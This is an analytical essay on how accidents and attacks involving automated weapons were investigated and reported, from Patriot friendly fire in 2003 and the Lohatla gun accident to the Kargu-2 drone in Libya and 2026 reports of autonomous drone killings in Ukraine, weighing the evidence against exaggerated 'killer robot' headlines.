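In April 2003, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names him as Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board examined both losses but published only a summary of its secret report. The summary doesn't state which mode the battery that hit White was in or what its crew saw, so readers cannot tell from it whether a person approved the launch. The Board also cautioned that investigators often had too little data to determine exact causes.

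It did identify three general weaknesses. The encrypted IFF mode "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. Air-defence systems shared so little data that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". The Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic", and operators were trained to trust the software.

The Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would call for such a design. In Iraq, though, the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,500 for every enemy missile. If the software had mistaken only one in 4,500 of those flights for a missile, the crews would have seen about as many false missiles as real ones. When real targets are this rare, even a classifier that is nearly always right can be a bad basis for firing.

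The Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control of the system's major actions. This may make real missiles harder to stop, because a crew that pauses to check a symbol has less time to fire. The Board judged that the Patriots had succeeded in eight of their nine engagements with real missiles and had probably succeeded in the ninth. *Patriots hold your applause* (2003) reports a more sceptical view from Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, who pointed out that the Patriots had met slower, easier targets than the Scud missiles of the 1991 Gulf War. The Board partly agreed, but thought the missiles' short range had made them fairly difficult targets.

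People misidentified targets too. In a third incident, an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy battery. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that the battery had mistakenly tracked the pilot's fighter first.

SpaceNews summarised the Board as finding that the Patriots had "too much autonomy", but the Board itself used the word "automatic". Either word can fit, depending on the definition, as with a ship's missile defences. In the Tornado shootdown, at least, the Patriot crew's approval did not prevent the error, because most of what the crew knew came from the software.

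### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007, eight anti-aircraft guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, at the South African army's training centre at Lohatla in the Northern Cape. Their crews were firing live ammunition at ground targets up to two kilometres to the north. The Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reports the account that the defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, gave parliament four days later. The gun at the right-hand end of the line stopped firing, and technicians repaired it while the others carried on. The repaired gun then swung all the way to the left and fired a burst along the line, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15.

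The gun was an Oerlikon GDF Mk 5, with two 35-millimetre barrels. Lekota said it had a manual mode and an "electric" mode. In electric mode, the barrels move within safety limits set on a computer. In manual mode, the crew sights the gun on its target and clamps the barrels to stop them moving sideways. All eight crews had set their guns to manual. If Lekota was right, no computer was aiming the gun when it killed people.

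The first reports gave a different account. The day after the accident, Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis (2007) wrote in *9 killed in army horror* that a "computerised" gun had swung wildly and sprayed hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty. In a passage reproduced in *A Taste Of The Future* (2007), by the technology blog Lemonodor, they added that an officer could not shut it down because a "computer gremlin" had taken over. Lemonodor compared this with the much shorter burst Lekota described and with Gizmodo's headline two days after the minister spoke, "Robot Cannon Goes Berserk, Kills 9".

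The press continued to describe the gun as a robot even after better information was available. Time repeated the minister's account of a single short burst but described the guns as "robotic cannons" that could acquire targets and reload themselves. The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) asked whether a software glitch was to blame. On the same day, Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007) reported that Jim O'Halloran of *Jane's Land-Based Air Defence* thought a jammed shell had probably set off other ammunition and spun the turret. He said "it is not a robot gone out of control". Four days later, Democracy Now! still used the headline *Robotic Gun Kills Nine South African Soldiers* (2007). MountainRunner's *Automation not a factor in ‘Robotic rampage’?* (2007), a blog post on O'Halloran's remarks, observed that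 the presence of automation can change the whole debate over an accident.

There was good reason to suspect the software. Richard Young, an electronics engineer whose company had worked on upgrades of South Africa's air-defence artillery in the 1990s, said in an interview that Lemonodor quotes that he had seen a gun go out of control several times during trials. He had also heard that Oerlikon warned against putting this model under fully automatic control. The army automated its guns anyway, and did so without the maker's help because South Africa was then under an arms embargo.

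### The South African inquiry

In January 2008, Lekota announced the findings of a military board of inquiry. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reports that on gun 124 the connection had broken between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun from side to side. Judging by its name, the "hand-motor actuator selector" lever switches that movement between a hand crank and a motor. The board's engineers and scientists learned that a pin had failed on a similar gun in another country, and that the manufacturer had never told South Africa. Ten of the army's 48 guns had sheared pins. The board advised inspecting all the guns and redesigning the weapon. Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, adds that the board and the police both ruled out a software glitch and human negligence.

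The sheared pins are the best evidence of a mechanical cause, because they are physical damage, were found in about one gun in five, and match a failure abroad. They also show that the South African National Defence Union, which represents soldiers, was right to worry about the other guns. According to Sowetan's *Doubts over weapons safety* (2007), the union had demanded a month earlier that the army withdraw all such weapons until independent experts had checked them. The newspaper called the weapon "computerised", which drew attention to its computer rather than to the mechanical part that failed.

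A broken connection in the turning mechanism could explain why the gun swung, but not why the clamp failed to hold it or why it fired. Young remained sure somebody had been negligent. He believed the gun lacked end-stops, which would have blocked the swing and disconnected the mounting's electrical and hydraulic systems. Pieter Groenewald, an opposition member of parliament, later asked why the gun's fixed safety pins had not kept it within its firing area.

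Even the length of the burst is unclear. Lekota said that one barrel fired 15 to 20 shots in an eighth of a second, whereas Engelbrecht reported eight shells in two seconds. An early news report that Lemonodor quotes gave the rate of fire as 550 shells a minute. At that rate, the gun would fire about one shell in an eighth of a second and take roughly two seconds to fire 15 to 20, so one of Lekota's two figures is almost certainly wrong.

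The board's full report could presumably answer some of these questions, but the government withheld it. The Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008) reports that Groenewald reminded Lekota that he had promised a transparent investigation. Politicsweb's *Release Lohathla Report* shows Groenewald still asking for the report under a later minister, Lindiwe Sisulu. A mechanical failure remains by far the most likely cause. But the board belonged to the same armed force that had modified the guns and run the exercise, and outsiders could not check how it had ruled out software and negligence.

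### SWORDS in Iraq

The Lohatla accident revived old stories about other runaway guns. In October 2007, Lemonodor copied a reader's comment that repeated one such rumour, that "something similar" had happened with a SWORDS robot.

SWORDS was a bomb-disposal robot that carried a machine gun. Before any had gone to war, the Los Angeles Times' *Army’s Latest Recruits for Iraq* described it as a "remote-controlled" robot. A soldier steered it and fired its gun through a terminal. The army first declared it ready in 2004, but Lemonodor's *SWORDS* (2007) reports that safety concerns delayed it because the robots sometimes spun out of control. Engineers reworked them, and three went to Iraq in the summer of 2007.

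In April 2008, Kevin Fahey, the US Army's programme executive officer for ground forces, told a robotics conference in Pittsburgh that the SWORDS robot's "gun started moving when it was not intended to move". *Popular Mechanics* first reported the remark. According to Magnuson's *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight*, Fahey also said that the gun had never fired by itself, but that "everybody lost confidence in it". He warned that if something went badly wrong with an armed robot, the army might be unable to field another for 10 to 20 years.

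The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008) reported that the machines had turned on their "fleshy masters" almost as soon as they reached Iraq, and joked about a rebellion of "kill-droids". Gizmodo's headline, *Combat Robot Attempts Rebellion Against Human Masters in Iraq*, continued with "Army Pulls Plug for 10-20 Years". This presented Fahey's warning about a possible future accident as a decision the army had already taken.

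The manufacturer, Foster-Miller, corrected the story. In Gizmodo's *Combat Robots Not Being Withdrawn From Iraq Says Company, Human Masters Safe*, its spokesperson Cynthia Black called the story "an urban legend" and listed three times a robot had moved without a command. The causes were a loose wire, a broken solder joint and a burnt-out motor, which let one robot slide backwards down a hill. Engadget reported that all three incidents happened before the robot passed its safety certification in 2006. They therefore happened before any SWORDS went to Iraq. Fahey himself wrote in an email that the robots were still deployed.

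Black had a product to defend, and we have only her company's word for the dates of the faults. "Urban legend" was also too strong, because the faults were real, and a machine gun that swings because of a loose wire endangers anyone near it even though it has not selected a target. The army evidently remained worried. Robert Quinn, a Foster-Miller vice president, told Magnuson that senior officers had kept the robots behind sandbags in fixed positions for safety reasons. If a mobile weapon could not move, he asked, "why not just put it on a tripod?" A later magazine item, *Gun-toting robots*, gives "involuntary movements" as one of the reasons for the restriction. The websites were wrong about the rebellion, the place and the withdrawal, but they were right that the army had lost trust in the robot because it moved unexpectedly.

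### Where the blame went

After the Tornado's loss, officials spread the blame so widely that no one in particular bore much of it. Caplin (2004), the British minister who reported to parliament, said that "no single cause was to blame". Central Command had cleared the Patriot crew, and the British board listed the programmers' criteria for classifying targets, the crew's training, the planned routes and the aircraft's equipment as factors. That may be a fair description of the accident, but it makes it hard to say who should have tightened the criteria, which, together with the missing IFF reply, led the system to classify a friendly aircraft as a missile.

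At Lohatla, technicians had worked on the gun minutes before it killed people, so maintenance was an obvious possible cause. Lekota instead pointed to the manufacturer, which he said had reported neither the earlier pin failure nor the maintenance the pins required. He would not name the company and had not decided whether to act against it. Young's complaint about the end-stops implied that the army was at fault, since whoever prepared the range should have checked them. These explanations can all be true, since a design flaw can cause a pin to break and the lack of a second safeguard can make that failure deadly.

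Headline writers blamed the SWORDS robot, as if it had wanted to rebel. Fahey said the army had been too hasty, developing it under an "urgent needs" request without thorough engineering. His criticism was more useful, because an army can change how it tests a weapon before sending it to war.

### Which failures became robot stories

Software contributed most to the Patriot losses, but reporters generally covered them as friendly fire. On the day the Tornado was lost, PBS (2003) quoted a British spokesman who said that "a Patriot missile battery" had engaged it. A Fox News headline two years later referred to "missile problems". The Register covered all three failures. Its *'System error' downed RAF Tornado* (2004) has a sober headline, while its reports on Lohatla and SWORDS described a berserk cannon and treacherous war robots. The death tolls do not explain the difference, since the Lohatla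 gun killed more people than the Patriots did and SWORDS killed nobody.

These few headlines cannot establish a general pattern, and they may have other explanations. The Register published its Tornado article after an inquiry had finished and a minister had made a statement, but published its Lohatla article while investigators were still at work. SWORDS was also a robot in the ordinary sense of the word, so its headlines were wrong about the rebellion, not about the robot. A fairer test would compare first-day reports of many accidents, some involving machines that look like robots and some not, and count how often each report mentions a robot and how often it mentions the crew.

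## The Kargu-2 drone in Libya

Headline writers introduced the idea of runaway robots in the Lohatla and Iraq cases, but in Libya the alarming wording came from official investigators. In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitors the arms embargo for the Security Council, reported that "lethal autonomous weapons systems" had attacked retreating forces during the civil war. Its example was the Kargu-2, a small drone made by the Turkish company STM. By the end of May, some websites reported that a drone had hunted down a man without orders. The Panel had not written that, but its wording was ambiguous enough to make the claim hard to dismiss.

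### Harpy and Harop

The Kargu-2 is a loitering munition, so it can circle during the search for a target. Depending on the design of such a munition, either a person or the weapon itself does the searching, as two Israeli examples show.

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) developed the Harpy in the 1980s to destroy air-defence radars. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's teaching case for the ICRC's online casebook, reprints James Vincent's Verge article on how it works. A launch crew fires the Harpy from the ground into a target area, where it can stay for up to nine hours, scanning for the emissions of air-defence radars and diving on any it finds. The launch crew chooses the area and the kind of signal, but not the individual radar. Radar crews often switch off their radars to hide from such weapons, but the Harpy can fly for so long that it may still be overhead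 when they switch them on again.

The Harop, a later IAI design, carries a camera and can be used as a remote-controlled weapon. An operator watching the video can pick out a target, direct the weapon onto it and break off the attack.

The Harpy, like a ship's missile defences, is autonomous under the ICRC's definition but automatic under Annett and colleagues' definition. IAI advertises the Harpy as "an autonomous weapon for all weather". Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, told Vincent that people had long disagreed over whether loitering munitions count as lethal autonomous weapons, because the line between automation and autonomy had moved over the decades.

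The Kargu-2 is a quadcopter with a camera, and STM has advertised software that lets it attack vehicles and people. Army Recognition's *Expodefensa 2017 Kargu 2 multi-rotor attack UAV launched by STM* (2017) lists a weight of 6.2 kilograms, a range of 5 kilometres, a top speed of 72 kilometres an hour and an endurance of ten minutes. Flying 5 kilometres at top speed takes just over four minutes, which would leave less than six minutes to search. Whoever launched the drone would have to be close by and know roughly where the enemy was. It would search for far less time than a Harpy, but its software could still select which lorry or soldier to hit.

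### Two paragraphs in a 548-page report

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya mentioned the Kargu-2 in an account of how Turkish equipment had changed the course of the war. Turkey backed the Government of National Accord (GNA) in Tripoli against the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a commander based in the east. On 27 March 2020 the GNA's prime minister announced an offensive. According to the Panel, Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops were then "hunted down and remotely engaged" by unmanned combat aircraft or by "lethal autonomous weapons systems". The Panel gave the Kargu-2 as its example of the autonomous systems and also mentioned "other loitering munitions" without naming them. The unmanned combat aircraft included the Bayraktar TB2, a larger Turkish drone that a crew flies from the ground. The Panel said the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data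 connectivity" with an operator, and called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

The Panel's "or" leaves open which kind of aircraft made any given attack. The word "remotely" suggests an operator, which seems to conflict with the sentence about programming. But the Panel also used "remote air attacks" and "remote air technology" for drone warfare in general, so it may only have meant that the attacks came from a distance.

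The sentence about programming is stronger evidence of autonomy. "Find" implies that the weapon looks for its target after launch, and "programmed" implies that somebody had set it up to do so. The most natural reading is that the GNA's side had drones prepared to search and attack alone. The lack of a required data link is weaker evidence, because a weapon that doesn't require a link may still have one that its operator uses, and a drone with terminal guidance can do without a link once its operator has marked a target. The Panel did not say that any particular Kargu-2 had searched and attacked alone, what it had hit, or whether it had killed anyone.

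The Panel did mention "significant casualties", which Vincent, in an otherwise careful article, took to be casualties among Haftar's forces generally. He seems to have misread the passage. The Panel had just mentioned the Pantsir S-1, a Russian-made air-defence system, and wrote that "these" suffered the casualties even when their crews relied on optical sensors to avoid jamming. "These" only makes sense as a reference to the Pantsirs. Their crews may also have been killed, but the Panel did not say so, and it attributed the losses to piloted and autonomous drones together.

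Most coverage dated the attack to March 2020, but the only March date in the passage is for the prime minister's announcement. The GNA regained the western coast in April and had pushed Haftar's forces away from Tripoli by early June, so the fighting went on for weeks. In its table of embargo violations, the Panel listed 27 May as the date it identified the Kargu-2. The Panel described "continual harassment" of the retreating troops, but reporters wrote of a single incident.

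The same table lists a Harpy, identified on 6 April. IAI built the Harpy, a 1980s design, to find radars, and a Pantsir has a radar. If the Panel counted the Harpy among the "other loitering munitions", "fire, forget and find" may partly describe that older weapon. This is only a possibility, since the Panel reported no Harpy attack on a Pantsir and named only the Kargu-2 as an example of an autonomous weapon.

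It is also unclear how the Panel knew about the programming. Its sentence about the programming has no footnote, and the annex on the Kargu-2 is an infographic. For its wider account of the fighting, the Panel cited confidential military sources, UN mission reports, published analyses and social media. *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye*, an article on the French military website Theatrum Belli, pointed out that the war and the pandemic had forced the Panel to gather most of its evidence from a distance. The article expressed doubt that anyone without equipment to intercept the drones' radio signals could establish that the drones were fully autonomous.

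The Panel was probably vague because its task was to look for breaches of the arms embargo. It held Turkey responsible for transferring the Kargu-2 to Libya. That transfer was a breach whichever mode the drone's users chose, so the Panel did not need to find out whether an operator had approved each strike.

### From "programmed" to "rogue"

The passage became widely known in May 2021, when New Scientist reported on it and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published *Was a flying killer robot used in Libya? Quite possibly*, by the analyst Zachary Kallenborn. His main claim was that if an autonomous attack had killed anyone, it would probably be the first known killing by an AI-based autonomous weapon. But he also called the drone's deployment "a new chapter in autonomous weapons" without attaching that condition, and Gizmodo quoted the phrase.

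Other outlets then shortened the Panel's sentence. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) quoted it as "hunted down and ... engaged", omitting "remotely", the one word that hinted at an operator. But Axios also added "if confirmed" and told readers that nobody knew whether soldiers had died. CNET's version, quoted in Slashdot's *Autonomous Drone Attacked Soldiers in Libya All on Its Own*, had the troops "hunted down and remotely engaged by lethal autonomous weapons systems". CNET had cut the piloted drones from the middle of the quotation without marking the gap, which left the autonomous weapons as the only possible attackers.

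Several outlets wrote that the drone had been in "autonomous mode". That phrase does not appear in the Panel's two paragraphs, but the manufacturer, STM, advertises "autonomous and manual modes". The New York Post described a "'highly effective' autonomous mode", according to a Business Insider article reposted by the anti-drone group Upstate Drone Action as *A Rogue Killer Drone ‘Hunted Down’ a Human Target*. The Panel had used "highly effective" to describe the combination of piloted and autonomous drones against the Pantsirs. *New era of robot war may be underway unnoticed*, in the Bangladeshi newspaper The Daily Star, put "autonomous mode" in quotation marks and attributed it to the UN report. The trade site Airforce Technology also attributed to the UN the claim that the drone had attacked in "a fully autonomous mode".

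Business Insider's headline added that the drone was "rogue" and had attacked "without being instructed to". A rogue drone would be one that acts against its instructions, but by the Panel's account somebody had programmed these weapons to attack, and they attacked the enemy of the side that used them, though nobody may have chosen the individual targets. The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time* kept the "may" in its headline but also added "without being instructed to". The Daily Star, the British tabloid, replaced the convoys and retreating troops with one soldier, whom it said the drone had targeted as he tried to retreat. Military Africa (2021) went furthest and reported that the drone had killed its human target.

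Some outlets reported the uncertainty. Connecticut Public's *A Military Drone With A Mind Of Its Own* (2021), an NPR story with a fanciful headline but careful text, noted that the Panel had not explicitly reported any deaths. It also cited McDonald's observation that the Panel had not made clear whether the drone was operating autonomously or manually. Even so, NPR wrote that the drone "had the capacity to operate autonomously, which means there is no human controlling it", although a human may well be controlling a drone with that capacity. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) also noted that the Panel had not specified whether anyone was killed. In The New York Times' *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021), published on 3 June, Kallenborn himself said it was unclear whether anyone had allowed the drone to select its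 own target. When the newspaper asked about the report, the UN declined to comment and STM did not reply.

Coverage conveyed the doubt about whether the drone had killed anyone better than the doubt about whether it had operated autonomously. CNET wrote that the drone had "possibly killed" soldiers but stated as fact that it had attacked them "all on its own". The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, also called the deaths unclear, while the title of its entry describes the drone as both "autonomous" and "remotely used". The lack of a death toll in the Panel's report was easy to notice, but a reporter had to read one sentence quite closely to see that it described a capability and not an event.

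### The sales text and the denials

STM had long advertised the Kargu as a weapon that could attack autonomously. MilitaryLeak's *KARGU Autonomous Rotary Wing Attack Drone* (2018) carries product text that describes an "autonomous and precise hit" and lists the targets as "vehicle, person etc." This could mean only terminal guidance. In the stronger description that The Independent attributed to STM in 2021, the drone uses machine learning to classify objects, and so to select targets as well as engage them.

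After the story spread, STM issued a denial, but it is not clear what the company was denying. The headline of Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* implies that the Kargu-2 cannot strike autonomously, but the article's first sentence reports a denial that anyone had used the drone that way in Libya. Denying that the drone had the capability would contradict STM's own advertising, or at least the way most people would read it, while denying that anyone had used the capability in Libya would not.

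Ismail Demir, the head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, said that "technologically, we can put this capability on the field" but denied that it had been used, in remarks translated in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. He insisted that Turkish forces engaged only targets they had identified with complete certainty, that they had a clear procedure for giving the final order, and that a human controlled the drone's navigation to the target.

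Demir was describing how the Turkish armed forces are supposed to operate. The Panel described an offensive by the GNA's forces, with Turkish advisers, and did not say who launched the Kargu-2s. If Libyan crews launched them, a Turkish procedure for final orders is weak evidence of how the drones were used. Demir also had a motive for his denial, since the Panel had just accused his government of breaking the embargo. His admission about the technology is more persuasive than the denial because it did not help his case.

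STM had commercial reasons to advertise autonomy. Armies that expect radio jamming will pay for a drone that works without a radio link, and software that recognises people makes a drone seem advanced to buyers. After the UN report, however, the same claim linked STM to what might have been the first killing by an AI weapon. Ulrike Franke, a senior policy fellow at the European Council on Foreign Relations, told The New York Times that several makers of loitering munitions claimed their systems could act autonomously, but that it was difficult to establish how autonomous they were.

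Critics of autonomous weapons had their own reason to take the sales text at face value. In George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021), Kallenborn said the incident showed that groups such as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots were not talking about science fiction. A named weapon in a real war supported that case far better than a hypothetical one, and advocates of a treaty soon cited it. The seller and the critics therefore both had reasons to stress what the drone could do, and little to gain from pointing out that it might not work very well.

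### Having a capability and using it

Franke did not think Libya was a turning point. Armies had already used loitering munitions in several conflicts, and the Panel had not said how independently those in Libya acted or what effect they had. Middle East Eye reported her view that only the label was new. McDonald added that long-range rockets and howitzers had struck the same forces, which makes it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

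Kallenborn thought the Panel had "heavily" implied an autonomous attack on people, but his main worry did not depend on whether one had happened. He told George Mason University that nobody knew whether the Kargu-2 had attacked people autonomously, only that it could. The remaining question was whether an operator had decided to use it that way. On STM's description, the software already exists and the operator only has to select a mode. Turning the police robot in Dallas into a machine that could choose its own victim would be a larger step.

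He also explained why the difference between the Kargu-2 and the Harpy matters. The Harpy looks for radar signals, which people don't emit, whereas software that looks for people in camera images might mistake a child for a soldier, or a farmer's rake for a gun. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone*, a legal analysis published by the US military academy at West Point, notes that the laws of war generally allow attacks on retreating soldiers, but not on those who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. According to the analysis, software might recognise surrender when a soldier throws down a weapon, but would have more trouble if the soldier were unconscious or could not get rid of the weapon.

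Kallenborn's argument is weak where he is confident about what the drone can do. That confidence rests on STM's advertising, Demir's remark and the Panel's sentence about programming, none of which shows how well the software finds a soldier on a battlefield. In *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, judged that the drones could probably detect moving objects and perhaps tell people from cars and buildings. It thought they probably could not rank their objectives, adapt complex tactics or make legal judgements. UNIDIR also counted programming the drones as a form of human control, and concluded that they were "probably not quite killer robots".

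That conclusion applies a strict standard for autonomy. A drone that dives on the first human shape it detects would meet the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, and poor software would make it more dangerous to bystanders. The warning about the Kargu-2 is therefore reasonable even if the drone's abilities were modest, but the reports that it had killed a man on its own lacked adequate evidence.

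Kallenborn told Vincent that a Kargu-2 looks the same in either mode, so video of an attack would not have settled what happened. The drone's mission data, its crew's orders or their honest testimony might have. Radio intercepts of the kind Theatrum Belli discussed would need to cover the whole flight. If the link went silent only in the last few seconds, an operator could have chosen the target and handed over to terminal guidance, whereas silence from launch to impact would suggest that the drone had found the target itself. To show that the drone had killed someone, investigators would also have needed to match its fragments to a body, since artillery was hitting the same troops.

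Later studies focused more on the law than on establishing the facts. The Lieber Institute wrote only that its question about wounded and surrendering soldiers "may have been relevant" in Libya. Rešlová built her teaching case around the Panel's paragraphs and introduced it by saying an autonomous weapon "might have been deployed". In June 2026, New Scientist reported on a test in Ukraine under the headline *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*, which implies that there was no earlier confirmed killing in Libya. The magazine had helped to spread the Libya story five years before.

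## Reports of autonomous killing in Ukraine

Two reports from Ukraine are better supported than the 2021 story of a "first autonomous attack" in Libya. In June 2026 a Ukrainian drone maker said that ten drones had hunted down Russian soldiers near Bakhmut while nobody was in contact with the aircraft. In August, Ukrainian investigators told The New York Times that a Russian drone with target-recognition software had killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia. Both events are unusual, as people still fly most of the small attack drones in the war.

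### The drones in everyday use

Pilots fly some drones by radio or through an optical fibre that unwinds behind the aircraft. Jammers cannot block the signal in the fibre, so the pilot can keep control up to impact. Other drones fly to coordinates that people enter before launch, and attack that point regardless of what is there. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), the New York Times report on Zaporizhzhia, describes these as the usual methods in earlier models.

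Some drones fly to a destination that people have chosen in advance. They find their way by comparing the view from a camera with stored pictures of the ground, which works even where the enemy jams satellite navigation. Although this ability to recognise a route can look like a new kind of machine judgement, Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons, points out that Tomahawk cruise missiles used a version of it in the 1980s.

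Terminal guidance has spread quickly. In 2025 Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* cited a finding by the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, that neither side was yet using AI drones at scale. In January 2026 Charter 97's *NYT* (2026), a summary of an earlier New York Times report, described growing use of drones that finish an attack without the operator. By August, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), both armies had used machine vision at scale, but only to lock on to targets an operator had already chosen.

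NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reported in October that dozens of Ukrainian units use an "autonomous drone" called the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, made by the Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law. The term could apply whether or not a person picks the target. When WhoWhatWhy visited the firm's team, the firm's system could already tell a truck from a decoy or a tank, but a man named Denys still described drones that "take off and do the job on their own" as a future development.

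Drones that select their own targets remain much rarer, although accounts differ on how rare. Kramer calls the Russian system experimental. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, wrote on 3 July that Russia had begun using an autonomous version of its Molniya drone on a large scale in Zaporizhzhia, according to Kostenko's *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі* (2026), published the same day. Both descriptions may be accurate. Russian crews typically launch up to ten of these drones, at various times of day, according to sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026), which reads like publicity for the interceptors that shot some down. That is a lot for one city, but few compared with the 9 million or so drones that Ukraine alone budgeted for in 2026, roughly 25,000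 a day, according to Kryzhanivska's *Ukraine Drone Brief* (2026). There seems to be no public count of drones by type of guidance, so any percentage would be a guess.

### The test near Bakhmut

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told New Scientist about the test at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. In the account the magazine published on 10 June 2026, he said that about two years earlier ten quadcopters had flown to the front line near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar and switched to what he called "Terminator mode", in which software searched a set area and attacked whatever it found. *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) quotes him as saying there was "no connection to the drone at all". He said that nobody could see any video, and that people who then flew piloted drones over the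 area found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

If he is right, people chose the area, the software chose the victims after launch, and nobody could have stopped the attack. That would make each quadcopter an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition.

As the supplier of the technology, he should know how the drones worked and whether they had a link, but the deaths are an inference, because nobody watched the attack. Soldiers near Bakhmut also died from shelling and from piloted drones, so finding bodies afterwards is not enough to establish the cause of death. Footage of the same ground from shortly before the test would help a good deal, as would fragments from the bodies or the truck, or testimony from the unit that launched the drones.

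Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest in autonomous drones. Smith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* describes him as a professional gamer and wealthy games entrepreneur who now has a drone start-up. Ukraine's rules currently forbid fully autonomous targeting of people at the final stage. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), he wants the rules changed and is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs a person only at the last step. Officials at the same press event said the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies. A successful test helps him argue for that change. However, a cautious businessman would not normally volunteer that his technology had killed people in a way Ukraine now prohibits.

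The result he reported was also modest. The drones hit two soldiers and a truck. If each of these three targets took only one drone, the other seven found nothing, missed, or hit something already struck. If he had invented the result as an advertisement, he would probably have claimed more. His boast that "everything will be dead" is much weaker evidence, because supporting it would require a count of everyone in the area beforehand. One academic who spoke to New Scientist drew the opposite conclusion to his, saying that the test must have shown the military value of keeping people in the loop.

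A Ukrainian commander said his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems in which people make the key decisions, according to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026). This doesn't contradict Kokhanovskyy, who described a single test two years earlier rather than normal practice.

It is fairly likely, then, that Ukraine launched the drones as he described, and plausible that they killed the soldiers, but "confirmed" is too strong. Wilkins's Futurism article, *Autonomous Robots Confirmed to Have Killed Human Soldiers*, used the word in its headline although the confirmation was an interview with the supplier. *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test*, an AI-generated summary in the OECD's AI incident monitor, calls the test the "first confirmed instance" of AI systems causing deaths in combat.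 ntv's headline, *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026), is just as short but accurate. The German verb "soll" means that AI is said to have killed soldiers, and the summary under the headline attributes the claim to a weapons producer.

### The evidence from Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a small Russian drone that looks like a model aeroplane, flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. The Insider reports that it failed to get round a nearby building, hit a wall and exploded. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii.

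Kramer's account comes from Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined wreckage from this attack and others in the city. They concluded that people had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station, where it chose its own exact target, most likely the propane tanks. Some of the findings they relied on are much stronger evidence than others.

The Molniyas had no antennas. According to Meduza, the fatal drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. These findings rule out an ordinary radio pilot, but the drone could still have been flying to preset coordinates, which doesn't require an antenna for a pilot either.

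The drones also carried cameras. They had no radio link or fibre, so only the drone's own computer could use the images. That computer was an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a module that costs a few hundred dollars and is sold to students and start-ups. Nvidia confirmed the model from photographs. Kateryna Bondar, the CSIS researcher, called the module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. The module is good evidence that the drone could process images on board, but software can do that just for navigation. In August, Ukraine's military intelligence reported finding the same module in a Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom.

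Terrain pictures on the module suggest that the Molniya navigated by landmarks, much as a Tomahawk does. If investigators had found only those pictures, the most natural conclusion would have been that the drone was flying to a fixed point people had chosen.

The module was not encrypted, and Ukrainian officials said they could read in its code which types of object the software had been trained to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. This suggests that the drone could select targets, because a drone that only flies to coordinates does not need a list of target types.

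Outsiders have had the least opportunity to check this part. The reporters photographed hardware from two drones that had not exploded, but the description of the code comes from the officials. Meduza noticed that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the New York Times article. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has reasons to publicise both Russian recklessness and the Western chips in Russian weapons.

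Yet Beskrestnov had warned about the autonomous Molniya three days before these deaths, and investigators had already found wreckage with a camera and a minicomputer but no antenna, so Ukrainian officials did not invent it to explain the deaths. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently the defence minister, also acknowledged that Ukraine was testing its own target-selecting systems in Crimea, which would be an odd admission in a campaign to shame Russia for doing the same. The case that this type of drone selects targets is strong, but the case that this particular drone had selected a tank before it hit the wall is somewhat weaker, because it is inferred from how the software normally behaves.

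### What a reporter can check in wreckage

A reporter who sees the remains of a drone, or talks to someone who has, can ask about each part separately.

| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
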